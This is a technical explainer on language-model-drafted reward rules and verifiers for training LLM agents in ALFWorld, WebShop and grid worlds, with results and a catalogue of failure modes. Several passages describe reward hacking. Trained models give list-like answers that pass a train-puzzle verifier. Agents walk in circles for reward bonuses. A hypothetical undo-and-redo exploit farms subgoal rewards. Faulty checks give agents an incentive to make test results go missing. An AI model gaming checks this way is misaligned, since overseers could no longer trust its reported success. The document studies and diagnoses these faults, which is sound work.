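At each step, the policy also receives a short text version of this record, along with the task, the latest output and the previous step, but not the full history. This kept prompts on ALFWorld to about 180 tokens, compared with 1,300 for an agent that rereads everything. The record also gives the policy the facts that determine its reward. For example, one rule subtracts 0.1 for reopening a container that the agent has already searched. Without the list of searched containers, the policy could not tell a first opening from a second, and the penalty would look random.

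A drawback of sharing the record is that a single tracking error can affect both the policy's input and its progress reward. If the tracker doesn't register that the agent has picked up the mug, the policy's input still lists the agent's hands as empty, and the agent gets no reward for the progress. Only the terminal reward would still be correct, because it comes from the simulator.

The fields also limit what the rules can reward. For WebShop, the tracker records the current search query, the product on the screen, the options selected, the options still missing and whether the agent is ready to buy. None of these fields shows whether the product is the right one, and the finished rules contain no reward for a good search. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured progress in WebShop with information from the program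 that grades the final purchase, including matches on attributes and price. This information makes it possible to credit the agent for finding the right product, but a real shop has no such program.

The tracker also has to read the object and destination, or the required options, from the user's request. Xie and colleagues tested trained policies on reworded requests, but they gave the tracker the original wording, so the test doesn't show whether the tracker can handle new wording.

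### Asking for the rules

With the fields settled, the designer can write the request. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the task family, the seven available commands, the fields and several example transitions. They asked for three groups of shaping terms, namely rewards for progress, penalties for errors and a small cost per step. The total reward for a step is:

$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{env}} + r_t^{\mathrm{prog}} - r_t^{\mathrm{err}}$$

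The first term is the environment's own score or success signal, and the third includes the step cost. The researchers fixed the first term in advance, so GPT-5.5 could decide how to reward the steps toward a goal but not what counted as success.

They also required that code be able to compute every rule from the record before the command, the command, the simulator's reply and the record afterward. They ruled out using a language model as a judge during rollouts. Each condition had to refer explicitly to a field, a command, an observation or a change in the record. For example, a condition could be "the agent opens a container that is already in searched_containers" but not "the agent searches efficiently."

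The example transitions show the drafting model what counts as progress. Besides the four changes of subgoal, they include two negative cases. Returning to a place without finding anything new counts as no progress, and leaving the destination when it is time to put the object down counts as a step backward. Without such examples, the model would have to infer what the designer considers a mistake.

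The request therefore already contained much of the design. It listed invalid commands, repeated steps without progress, wrong destinations and steps backward as behavior to penalize, and the finished ALFWorld rules penalize all four. It also listed putting an object down too early, which has no penalty of its own in the finished rules. The finished rules add penalties for looking around during placement and for wandering after the search, which either GPT-5.5 or the researchers may have introduced.

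The published prompt leaves the reward values almost entirely open. It calls for a small penalty for each step but sets no limit on how large the other shaping terms may be relative to the reward for success. It also doesn't specify whether a policy may earn the same reward twice.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, settled both points themselves. They too had a language model write the criteria before training, one set per type of task, and used no judge model during training. The criteria fall into three categories: finding relevant information, carrying out a required operation, and issuing an invalid command. Each category has a fixed budget, split equally among its criteria. If the budget for required operations is 1 and the model writes five criteria, each is worth 0.2. If it writes ten, each is worth 0.1, so a longer list doesn't increase the total.

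To control repetition, they calculate two rewards for each step. The first, *r*<sup>F</sup>, counts every criterion that the step meets. The second, *r*<sup>B</sup>, counts only positive criteria that no earlier step in the rollout has met. The combined reward is:

$$r = (1-\lambda)\,r^{\mathrm{F}} + \lambda\,r^{\mathrm{B}}$$

With the usual setting of λ = 0.8, a criterion counts for its full value the first time and a fifth of that each time after. The penalty for an invalid command appears only in the first reward, so it also shrinks to a fifth.

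Setting λ to 1 removes the reward for repetition, but it reduced success on ALFWorld from 92.0% to 88.3%. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that rewarding repetition is useful, because λ = 1 also removes the penalties for invalid commands. A designer who wants each milestone to count once can keep the penalties in a separate term, as Xie and colleagues do.

### Checking the draft and freezing it as code

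Xie and colleagues don't report how long they spent checking GPT-5.5's draft by hand or what they changed before programming it, so it is unclear how good the draft was. The table gives the finished rules for ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Simulator | Type | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Environment | The task ends in success | +3.0 |
| ALFWorld | Progress | The tracker moves to the next subgoal | +1.0 |
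| ALFWorld | Progress | Correct placement command | +0.5 |
| ALFWorld | Progress | Arrival at the destination | +0.2 |
| ALFWorld | Progress | Opening the destination, if it is a container | +0.2 |
| ALFWorld | Progress | Opening a new hinted container | +0.05 |
| ALFWorld | Progress | Visiting a new hinted type of location during the search | +0.02 |
| ALFWorld | Error | Invalid command | −0.3 |
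| ALFWorld | Error | Step backward late in the task | −0.3 |
| ALFWorld | Error | Going to the wrong copy of the destination | −0.3 |
| ALFWorld | Error | Command without effect, when no list of valid commands is available | −0.2 |
| ALFWorld | Error | Repeated lack of progress | −0.2 |
| ALFWorld | Error | Looking around during placement | −0.2 |
| ALFWorld | Error | Wandering after the search phase | −0.15 |
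| ALFWorld | Error | Returning to a location | −0.1 |
| ALFWorld | Error | Reopening a searched container | −0.1 |
| ALFWorld | Step cost | Every step | −0.01 |
| WebShop | Environment | Purchase that meets the request exactly | +3.0 |
| WebShop | Progress | Selecting a required option | +0.15 |
| WebShop | Progress | All required options selected, ready to buy | +0.10 |
| WebShop | Error | Buying before selecting all required options | −0.25 |
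| WebShop | Error | Selecting a wrong option | −0.10 |
| WebShop | Error | Going from one action to another and back | −0.10 |
| WebShop | Error | Clicking on a product already visited | −0.08 |
| WebShop | Error | Returning to the same detail page | −0.08 |
| WebShop | Step cost | Every step | −0.01 |

"Hinted" places are presumably those where the object is likely to be. The rewards for searching them are tiny, since looking in a cupboard is useful only if it leads to the object. The rules give these rewards only for new places, so the policy can't collect them repeatedly from the same cupboard. The much larger reward for reaching the next subgoal has no such restriction in the published table. A policy might be able to collect it twice by undoing a step and redoing it, depending on how the tracker handles steps backward.

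A short solution to the mug task shows how the ALFWorld rules work together. The example assumes that the countertop counts as a hinted location, that the tracker changes subgoals as described in the prompt, and that rewards add up when several rules apply.

| Command | Change of subgoal | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Go to countertop | find_object → take_object | 1.0 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 1.01 |
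| Take mug from countertop | take_object → reach_dest | 1.0 − 0.01 = 0.99 |
| Go to sink | reach_dest → place_object | 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.01 = 1.19 |
| Put mug in sink | place_object → done | 1.0 + 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.01 = 4.49 |

The rollout earns 7.68, of which only 3.0 is the terminal reward. If the agent carries the mug to the sink but never puts it down, it has already earned 3.19 when it reaches the sink, before further deductions. So the shaping terms make up much of the reward in ALFWorld, and a mistake in them could greatly affect training.

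In WebShop they are much smaller. Suppose a request requires a color and a size. A policy that searches, opens the right product, selects both options and buys it earns 3.35 in five steps. If the product has the right options but is too expensive, the same five steps earn 0.35. A policy that opens a product and buys it at once, without selecting any options, gets −0.28.

With the terminal reward alone, both failed purchases would earn nothing. The shaping terms give the more careful purchase a higher reward than the hasty one. But they also reward choosing the right options on the wrong product, because the tracker doesn't distinguish between products.

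WebShop can also grade purchases that meet only part of a request, but the finished rules give them no terminal reward, to avoid rewarding the policy for settling for a partial match. In SciWorld, the researchers did use the benchmark's partial scores. They divided each change in score by 33, so a task worth 100 points contributes about 3, similar to the reward for success in the other simulators. The additional milestones are mostly worth 0.08 to 2.0, and the policy can earn each only once.

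### Training with the finished rules

The main policy was Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Xie and colleagues left its weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, for each task family. Each adapter had about 2% as many parameters as the model, and each training run fit on a single graphics card.

The policy first learned to imitate recorded solutions. For WebShop, there were 1,571 of these, with about 15,000 steps in total. The policy then trained with reinforcement learning, using the drafted rules. It went through 200 shopping tasks once, with four rollouts per task and at most 15 steps per rollout. Scoring every step of those 800 rollouts with a live judge would have taken up to 12,000 calls. A penalty kept the policy from moving too far from its imitation-trained version.

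The table shows success rates for Qwen3-8B. The untrained model received the same record from the tracker.

| Test | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, seen games | 0.0% | 62.4% | 83.6% |
| ALFWorld, unseen games | 0.0% | 61.7% | 89.6% |
| WebShop | 22.5% | 62.2% | 76.8% |
| SciWorld, seen variants | 4.8% | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| SciWorld, unseen variants | 4.9% | 52.0% | 66.4% |

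Reinforcement learning also helped three other models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across all four models, it added roughly 13 to 28 percentage points on ALFWorld, 15 to 19 on WebShop and 5 to 15 on SciWorld. These gains include the effect of the terminal reward, so they overstate what the drafted shaping terms achieved.

To separate the two, the researchers repeated the WebShop training with only the terminal reward. Success reached 72.2%, compared with 76.8% for the full rules. Of the 14.6 points that reinforcement learning added, 10.0 therefore came from the terminal reward alone and the other 4.6 from the shaping terms. Taking the tracker's record away from the policy lowered success much more, to 61.2%. For this task, the tracker was more valuable as a memory for the policy than as a source of shaping terms.

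The average WebShop score, which gives partial credit, rose only slightly, from 83.1 with the terminal reward alone to 84.0 with the full rules. This would make sense if the shaping terms mainly turned nearly correct purchases into exact ones, for example by teaching the policy to select the last missing option.

The effect may have been modest partly because the policy was already good when reinforcement learning began. If it succeeds 62% of the time and all tasks are equally hard, all four rollouts in a group fail only about 2% of the time. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true share of groups with no success is higher, but most groups probably contained one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues started with a much weaker policy. When they sampled rollouts from the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B, 96.5% failed, and 85.6% of the groups contained no success. Shaping terms can help more when successes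 are that rare.

### How far to trust the 4.6 points

Xie and colleagues give the full result as 76.8% ± 0.2. That range comes from testing one trained policy with three random seeds. They trained with only one seed, so the ± 0.2 doesn't measure how much the result would change if they trained again.

Other WebShop experiments indicate the size of this variation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* reports standard deviations of 3.2 to 5.1 points across three training seeds for five ways of training a seven-billion-parameter model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the model Xie and colleagues used, and found a standard deviation of about 2 points for each of two methods. They averaged five evaluations per run, which removes some of the noise.

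If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points (2√2). If single runs have a standard deviation of 4 points, that figure rises to about 5.7. A gain of 4.6 points is 1.6 times the first figure and 0.8 times the second, so it could easily be chance. The runs by Xie and colleagues may vary less, because they were short and began from a policy that had already learned to shop.

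The researchers also removed the progress rewards, the error penalties and the step cost one at a time, and success fell each time. This supports the finding that the shaping terms help, but the evidence is weaker than three separate confirmations because all three runs were compared with the same full run. If that run was lucky, every alternative would look worse.

Evidence from comparisons with other training methods is mixed. With Qwen2.5-7B, TRCA succeeded on 83.8% of WebShop tasks, averaged over three training seeds, compared with 80.3% for GraphGPO. GraphGPO combines rollouts into a graph of states, rather than using drafted rules, to work out which steps lead to success. The two methods differ in more than the reward, but removing either part of TRCA's reward lowered its results on all the benchmarks.

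Zhang, Shi and colleagues added rule-based rewards for progress and penalties for steps backward to GraphGPO. In a single run with Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop success was 69.8%, while GraphGPO without these additions averaged 77.0% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.2. On ALFWorld the difference was less than a point. One run isn't conclusive, and smaller rewards and penalties might have worked better. Still, adding rewards and penalties that look sensible can make training worse, perhaps especially if the training method already credits individual steps.

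The comparison with terminal reward covers only WebShop, where the shaping terms are small. Xie and colleagues didn't repeat it on ALFWorld, where these terms can exceed the reward for success, so nobody knows how much of the large gain there comes from them. They also didn't train a policy with a live judge, so it's unclear whether a judge would have given better results than the rules. They didn't try rules written by an engineer or a second draft from GPT-5.5 either. In the DoorKey grid world, the choice of draft mattered far more than the training seed.

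### When a language model also writes the tracker

In the main experiments, people still had to define the fields and write the tracker. Xie and colleagues therefore tried a more automatic version for WebShop, in which GPT-5.4 wrote both the tracker and the reward rules. They gave the model a description of the shop's pages and commands, a list of the kinds of options, and examples from the recorded solutions, but withheld their own tracker and the 500 test tasks.

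GPT-5.4 had to produce the fields, the code that updates them, the text version for the policy, the code that reads the policy's commands, the reward rules, and tests for all of this. The finished code could not call any model or use the network.

The researchers tested the code by replaying the recorded solutions through it, and a language model repaired the errors. The final version processed all 15,111 recorded states, 6,523 of them on product pages, without a failure. The checks covered whether the code ran, removed formatting marks from the page text, and could find the product's title and distinguish it from the options.

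These checks could find errors in how the code reads a page, but not a badly chosen reward. Because they replay recordings of successful purchases, they also rarely test the code on the mistakes a policy makes during training, such as buying too early, repeating the same steps or opening the wrong products.

Imitation worked about as well as before, with 61.2% success compared with 62.2% for the manual tracker. Reinforcement learning then raised success only to 65.8%, which is 11 points below the 76.8% for the manual version. (The gain of 4.6 points happens to equal the effect of the shaping terms in the earlier comparison, but the two have nothing to do with each other.)

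The generated reward rules may have caused the gap. After imitation, the policy acted almost equally well with either tracker, so the generated record must have been good enough to shop with. The final 65.8% is also lower than the 72.2% that the manual tracker reached without shaping terms, which would fit with the rules having done harm.

But the tracker changed along with the rules. Even a correct rule gives the wrong reward if the tracker supplies a wrong fact, for instance by marking an option as selected when it isn't. Such errors may have been rare after imitation and more common once the policy began to try other actions. The code that reads the policy's commands was also new, and a different model had written the rules.

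The researchers also tested the two versions differently. They tested the generated version once, with the policy always choosing its most probable output, and averaged three tests with random sampling for the manual version. This difference is unlikely to explain the 11-point gap, but it adds to the uncertainty from having only one training run for each version.

Training with the generated tracker and only the terminal reward would help find the cause. If success rose well above 65.8%, the generated shaping terms would be the likely problem. If it stayed about the same, the tracker or the code around it would be a more likely cause. The test would need several training seeds.

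## How drafted rules go wrong

The DoorKey experiments showed how much drafts of the same reward can differ. Wang, Tang and colleagues also read the reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written for such grid worlds, to find out why the bad ones failed. The recurring faults were bonuses that accumulate until they outweigh the reward for reaching the goal, and misreadings of the simulator's interface. A third fault, shaping too weak to matter, was rare. They give no counts, so their audit doesn't establish how often these faults occur. The other errors in this section come from studies of agents that use tools, write code or solve logic puzzles.

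### One draft against no shaping

In the main test, Haiku wrote a reward function in a single attempt from a description of the task and a short summary of the interface. The researchers had it draft a new function for each of ten seeds, trained an agent on each function for 3,000 episodes, and measured success over the last 100. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Task | No shaping | One drafted reward | Hand-written reward |
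|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8: take a key, open a door, reach the goal | 2.3 ± 1.1% | 58.3 ± 47.3% | 100.0 ± 0.0% |
| KeyCorridor: find the key to a locked room | 11.7 ± 5.3% | 31.2 ± 37.1% | 29.2 ± 17.8% |
| UnlockPickup: unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1 ± 0.3% | 15.8 ± 7.8% | 18.9 ± 5.2% |
| LavaGap: get past lava to the goal | 64.4 ± 23.7% | 38.2 ± 19.3% | 63.1 ± 15.6% |
| FourRooms: find the goal in four rooms | 27.2 ± 4.2% | 19.9 ± 6.5% | 17.7 ± 2.9% |

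On DoorKey-8×8, the average again combines good drafts with bad ones. If six drafts always led to success and four never did, the result would be 60 ± 52%, close to the actual one. A single drafted reward for this task therefore has a roughly even chance of working, while the hand-written reward worked every time.

On LavaGap and FourRooms, agents trained on the drafted rules did worse than agents trained without reward shaping. The gaps are roughly three standard errors with ten seeds each, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The hand-written reward also hurt performance on FourRooms, so the risk comes partly from shaping itself, whether a person or a model writes the reward.

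An extra reward can do harm because the agent maximises the total, and the behavior with the highest total may no longer be the one that reaches the goal. One form of shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays only for changes in it:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here *s′* is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Over a rollout of *T* steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted total is γ<sup>T</sup>Φ(s<sub>T</sub>) − Φ(s<sub>0</sub>). If the potential is zero at the end of every rollout, these terms add the same total to all rollouts from the same starting point, so they don't change which behavior is best. In the kitchen, the potential might be 1 while the policy holds the mug and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.98, picking up the mug adds 0.98 to the reward and putting it down subtracts 1, so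 each repetition loses 0.02 before discounting.

Drafting models do not usually write rewards in this form, and Wang, Tang and colleagues did not require it. A bonus that the agent can earn only once is safer than one it can earn at every step, but it can still change which route earns the most reward. The researchers don't explain the losses on LavaGap and FourRooms. One possible reason is that these tasks have no key to pick up or door to unlock, so a draft has little to reward except movement, which doesn't necessarily bring the agent closer to the goal.

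### Reward flooding

One drafted function for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of +0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.

An agent can collect more reward by walking in circles than by reaching the goal. The researchers trained with a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent that walked forward forever, at 0.02 per step, would collect a discounted total of 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. Turns earn nothing, but even if one step in four is a turn, the total is 1.5. Reaching the goal in the standard version of these grid worlds earns at most 1 and ends the rollout, so the agent can't collect any more reward for walking.

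A published draft for the same task contains a less obvious version. It pays 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, each only once, because the code records that the event has happened. It also pays 0.01 for each step on which the agent holds the key, so 25 steps of holding it earn as much as opening the door. In a short trial run the agent succeeded 29% of the time. (Wang, Tang and colleagues then had the model revise the function using the results of such runs, which a later section describes.)

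Both drafts reward something that a successful agent does or has, such as moving or holding a key, without checking whether the step brought the agent closer to the goal. This mistake is easier to avoid in the household tasks, because a rule can compare the tracker's record before and after a command and give a reward only if the record changed. This doesn't fully prevent the mistake, since the earlier policy that picked up the mug 15 times also produced a real change each time.

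Repeated penalties can also distort a reward. The same draft subtracts 0.02 per step once 80% of the time limit has passed. An agent that has not yet found the goal receives this penalty whatever it does, and the researchers suspect that the penalty discourages exploration.

### Misread interfaces

In the grid worlds, commands are numbers: 0 turns the agent left, 1 turns it right and 2 moves it forward. Some drafts treated these numbers as directions of movement, so a rule meant to reward a step in some direction could reward the agent for turning on the spot. Other drafts used fields that the simulator does not supply.

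The published draft reads the simulator's description of events with a command that returns empty text if the field is missing. If the field name were misspelled, the code would therefore run without crashing, but the agent would never receive the bonus.

Wang, Tang and colleagues got rid of these errors with a better prompt that defined all seven commands, explained the numbers in the agent's observation and listed every field the reward function could rely on. An automatic code check then found no undocumented fields or invalid command numbers in any first draft or final version from Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek V4 Pro.

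| Drafting model, complete prompt | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 ± 41.8% | 52.1 ± 44.3% |
| Opus 5 | 91.1 ± 28.1% | 84.2 ± 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 ± 1.6% | 62.7 ± 39.9% |

These results are for single, unrevised drafts. Haiku scored about 21 points higher on each task with the complete prompt than with the short one. Besides describing the interface, the complete prompt told the model to avoid repeated bonuses, make sure the agent could reach the shaping conditions, and keep shaping below the reward for success, so the interface description may not explain the whole gain.

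Code that uses the interface correctly can still reward the wrong thing. The spread in success between drafts remained large. Haiku's result on DoorKey-8×8 is consistent with eight drafts at 99% success and two at 0%, and Opus's is consistent with nine at 100% and one at 11%.

More information about the simulator can also hurt. In a separate test with up to three revisions per draft, the researchers removed the field that describes events in plain English. Removing it made almost no difference on DoorKey-8×8 but raised success on KeyCorridor from 55% to 87%. The drafts that had used the event text seemed to have overly specific rules. The gain could be partly luck, because the test used five seeds and the group with event text had a standard deviation of 41 points.

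### Shaping too weak to matter

If a bonus is very small compared with the reward for success, or the agent almost never meets the condition for earning it, training goes much as it would without shaping. On DoorKey-8×8, that means a success rate of about 2%. Wang, Tang and colleagues found this fault harder to identify than the others, because an agent may also fail to learn from a good reward.

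Whether a reward term is small enough to ignore also depends on the training algorithm. Even a tiny term can decide the advantages under GRPO, so a term that was negligible under PPO can become dominant when a designer moves the same rules to GRPO.

### Requirements that the rules leave out

A rule set can describe the result correctly and still omit something that the designer took for granted. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, using logic puzzles about trains. A model reads descriptions of several trains, is told which ones go east, and has to write a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". People, not a language model, designed the checking program, which tests whether the answer labels every train in the puzzle correctly.

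A model can also pass this test without finding a rule, by listing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. To detect such answers, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colors and other properties the same. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because it uses the old names.

GPT-5 nano gave list-like answers to 368 of 1,000 puzzles, including 184 of the 250 hardest. GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-5 mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. Some answers looked like rules but still contained a list, such as "a train goes east if it has one of these cars", followed by the names of individual cars.

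GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models gave no such answers, and Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. They had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The open Olmo models are better evidence. Olmo-3 32B gave no list-like answers, but Olmo-3.1 32B, which went through more reinforcement learning, gave 13.

The strongest evidence is a training experiment. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renamed puzzles, and recorded both scores throughout. In the first run, the scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed-puzzle score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the second run, the scores stayed together. Each kind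 of run was done only once, but the gap is large and has an obvious cause.

Drafted checks can have similar gaps. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote programs that decide whether an attempt at a task succeeded. For a task about locating damage on a plate, one of these programs tested only the interface of the submitted code, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the center of the plate. A better program placed damage at known points and compared the code's answers with those points.

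The mug rules also leave things out. A rule that checks only whether the mug is in the sink gives the same reward to a tidy rollout as to one where the agent empties every cupboard onto the floor. If the designer cares about the floor, the rules have to cover it, and the tracker needs a field for it.

### Rules that reject correct solutions

When language models write pass-or-fail programs, the programs reject correct attempts more often than they accept incorrect ones. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write such programs for 222 tasks that involve calling tools, changing records or repairing code. They then ran each program on correct and incorrect attempts that the model that wrote it had not seen. Depending on the model, the programs accepted between 21% and 70% of the correct attempts and rejected between 79% and 96% of the incorrect ones. Programs by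 GPT-6 Astra, the best overall of the 19 models, accepted 67% and rejected 95%.

Acceptance was lowest on tasks where the outcome depends on the state of an environment, averaging 28% across models, compared with 79% for checking tool calls. The kitchen and the web shop are both tasks of this kind, although the error may be less likely in text simulators with few commands.

Drafted rules often failed for trivial reasons. One program for a bank's customer service rejected all nine correct attempts because they used a harmless lookup of a customer's past disputes, which was missing from its list of permitted tools. Another counted the office items in an order by matching keywords, but its list lacked "Headphones". A third accepted a currency only in one standard notation. In each case, the model had turned one way of doing the task into a requirement.

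The models tested their programs before submitting them. Yin and colleagues closely examined 16 faulty programs. In half of them, the model had tested only solutions that the mistaken condition happened to allow. In the other half, the model never got a correct solution to pass but submitted the program anyway.

A program of this kind would supply the terminal reward. If it rejects only some correct attempts, as with the lookup, the policy learns to avoid a useful and permitted step. If it rejects everything, the terminal reward no longer affects the advantages, and the policy trains only on bonuses for intermediate steps, which aren't tied to the outcome. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, programs that rejected every attempt accounted for 88% to 96% of each model's wrong rejections.

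Zhang, Bai and colleagues found the same tendency on a set of command-line tasks, where the programs from their own improved drafting method accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Adding checks tends to make the problem worse. Their method normally tells the model to judge results rather than how the agent reached them, and to make each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong attempts. Without those instructions, the model wrote more checks, and its programs rejected more correct attempts. Agreement with the official verdicts on customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

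People also write checks that reject valid solutions. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of failed attempts on five benchmarks, which found that 10.7% were acceptable solutions. On OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, the figure was 8 out of 57, because the checks had missed other valid ways to do the task. On WorkArena, the audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 attempts, so overly strict checks are avoidable.

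### Correct rules with wrong facts

A correct rule can still reward the wrong thing if the tracker misreads what happened. One of the programs that Zhang, Bai and colleagues examined had to confirm that an airline or bank agent had checked a customer's identity. The database had no record of a check, but the program accepted a date of birth in the conversation as proof. A policy trained on that reward could learn to mention dates of birth without checking them. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tell the drafting model to rely on the database rather than the conversation when both bear on a question, because an agent can easily write that it has done something.

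While choosing their tasks, Yin and colleagues found several scoring programs in published benchmarks that misread results. One, used for 35 command-line tasks, counted skipped tests as passed. Another, for a task about removing dangerous code from web pages, opened a page in a browser and passed it if no alert appeared, so the page also passed when the browser failed to start. A third gave full credit when it found no test results, so an agent that did nothing could succeed.

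In all three cases the code treated a missing result as a good one. During training, this gives the agent an incentive to make results go missing, for instance by causing tests to be skipped or the browser to crash. A tracker should have a separate value for "unknown", and no rule should reward it. The same problem affects a household tracker that marks the mug as held after every "take" command unless it recognises an error message. If the message were worded differently, failed commands would earn reward.

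Wan and colleagues point out that, in robotics, written criteria can give strong guarantees only if the estimated state matches the real one. This is easier to achieve in a text simulator, but someone still has to write the code that reads the simulator's reports.

### Several payments for one event

The household rules that Xie and colleagues published can reward the same event under several rules. In the earlier solution to the mug task, reaching the sink earned +0.2 for arrival and +1.0 for the new subgoal, a total of six times the reward listed for arrival.

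The designer may intend this overlap, for a total of 1.2, but it is a mistake if someone set each value separately and never added them up. The risk is greater with drafted rules, because a language model asked for a list of good and bad behaviors may describe the same event in several ways.

Penalties can also overlap. If the policy carries the mug to the sink and then goes back to the countertop, it could receive −0.3 for a step backward, −0.15 for wandering and −0.1 for returning to a known location. The step penalty brings the total to −0.56, nearly twice the penalty for an invalid command.

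Even so, the detour could increase the total reward. If the tracker sets the subgoal back when the policy leaves the sink, returning would add 1.0 and 0.2 again, minus 0.1 for a known location and 0.01 for the step. The round trip would then add a net 0.53. A policy with 30 steps could go back and forth 13 times and put the mug down on the last step, for a total of 14.57 instead of 7.68 for the direct solution. Every such run would count as a success, so the problem would be visible in the number of steps but not in the success rate.

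There is no sign that this happened. The trained eight-billion-parameter policy needed an average of only 16 steps in unseen games. The tracker might not reset the subgoal. Or training may have been too short for the policy to discover the trick, since it started from a policy that imitated good solutions and penalized drifting away from it.

### Rules left behind by a changing task

Some rules are correct at first and become wrong later. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that changes to websites' layout, addresses and functions had broken 13 of the 46 problems in the part of OSWorld that uses the Chrome browser on real sites. The checks looked for page elements that no longer existed, and the measured success rate of one leading agent on these tasks was 28 points too low. In the more recent audit of failed attempts, broken tasks caused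 21.7% of the failures sampled from AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web. Some of these tasks relied on search engines that had shut down or pages that required visitors to prove they were human.

The set of tasks may change even when the simulator runs on the developer's own computer and stays the same. Suppose someone adds heated objects to the placing tasks without changing the rules. The policy finds an egg and carries it to the microwave, as the new task requires. The old rules list only the table as a destination, so they may count this trip, the step that distinguishes the new task from the old one, as wandering and subtract 0.15.

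### What a reader of the code can find

Some of these errors are visible in the code before training. Others depend on how the policy responds to the rules, or on facts outside the rules.

| Error | Visible in the code? | Typical sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flooding | Usually, as a bonus with no limit on repetition | Reward rises, success stays low, rollouts run to the step limit |
| Misread interface | Yes, by comparison with the interface description | A term never pays, or always pays on an unrelated command |
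| Shaping too weak | Rarely, since it depends on the policy and the algorithm | Reward and success both stay near zero |
| Missing requirement | Only by comparison with everything the designer wants | Reward and recorded success both rise; only a separate test disagrees |
| Rejection of correct solutions | Only if the reader thinks of the other solutions | No rollout of a task ever succeeds, even with a capable policy |
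| Tracker misreads the state | In the tracker, but not in the rules | Recorded success disagrees with the simulator's final state |
| Several payments for one event | The overlap is, its effect may not be | The same terms pay together on the same steps |
| Rules left behind | No, because the code has not changed | Success drops on some tasks, even for old versions of the policy |

A reward can also be wrong when no single line of it is faulty. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) describes training set-ups with deliberately planted faults. In one, an agent collects small and large treasures. Lowering the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5 makes it sensible to stay near the small ones instead of crossing the grid. In a simulated data center, the agent saves energy from moment to moment by switching the cooling targets back and forth, but breaks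 temperature limits that apply over several steps. At a simulated crossing, changing the lights rapidly lets more cars pass per second, but the queues get longer. Each reward looks reasonable when read, and the fault becomes clear only from the behavior that earns the most reward.

The policy's behavior also changes during training, so a rule set has no fixed error rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets this out for rewards of 0 or 1. The rules divide all possible attempts at a task *x* into those they accept and those they reject, and training maximises the probability that the policy θ produces an accepted one:

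$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,P_\theta(\text{attempt accepted} \mid x)\,\big]$$

The formula gives correct attempts and false positives the same reward. The set of accepted attempts stays the same throughout training, but the policy can shift from the correct ones to the false positives. Suppose 40% of an untrained policy's rollouts are correct and 0.1% are accepted because of an exploit. Only about one accepted rollout in 400 is wrong, so a check of a hundred would probably find none. If the exploit is easier to repeat on hard tasks than the real solution, its share can grow until most accepted rollouts use it. In the train puzzles, the two scores agreed for half the run, so a sample of accepted answers from the first 200 steps would have given little warning.

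## Checking the rules before training

Checks before training can catch many faults in a rule set. The quickest need only the code and some hand calculation, while slower ones need recorded attempts or a person's judgment. It makes sense to run the quick checks first, because code that crashes or rewards the policy for walking in circles needs fixing before its scores are worth comparing with a person's judgment.

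### Running the code on made-up inputs

Wang, Tang and colleagues run each drafted reward function in a sandbox that allows only basic operations such as absolute values, minimums and lengths. They call the function on dummy inputs, and if it crashes, the drafting model gets the error message and up to three more tries. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did much the same for a racing game, calling each function on randomly sampled states and actions and sending any error back to the model until the code ran.

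This check takes seconds and catches syntax errors, crashes and attempts to use forbidden functions. Drafts failed it so often that some of the secondary experiments by Wang, Tang and colleagues ended with fewer runs than planned.

Code may run without errors even though some of its rules have never been tested. For example, if the agent carries nothing in any of the dummy inputs, the line that rewards holding the key never runs. A better test has two inputs for each rule, one where the rule should apply and one where it narrowly fails to apply. The ALFWorld rules have 17 entries, so they would need about 34 short tests.

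Two more tests are easy to run at this stage. The first checks that calling the function twice on the same input returns the same finite number. The second checks that the function carries no state from one rollout to the next. The drafts of Wang, Tang and colleagues record which one-time bonuses they have already given, and the training software clears this record between rollouts. If the software failed to clear it, the agent would receive each bonus in the first rollout and never again, and training would continue without a crash.

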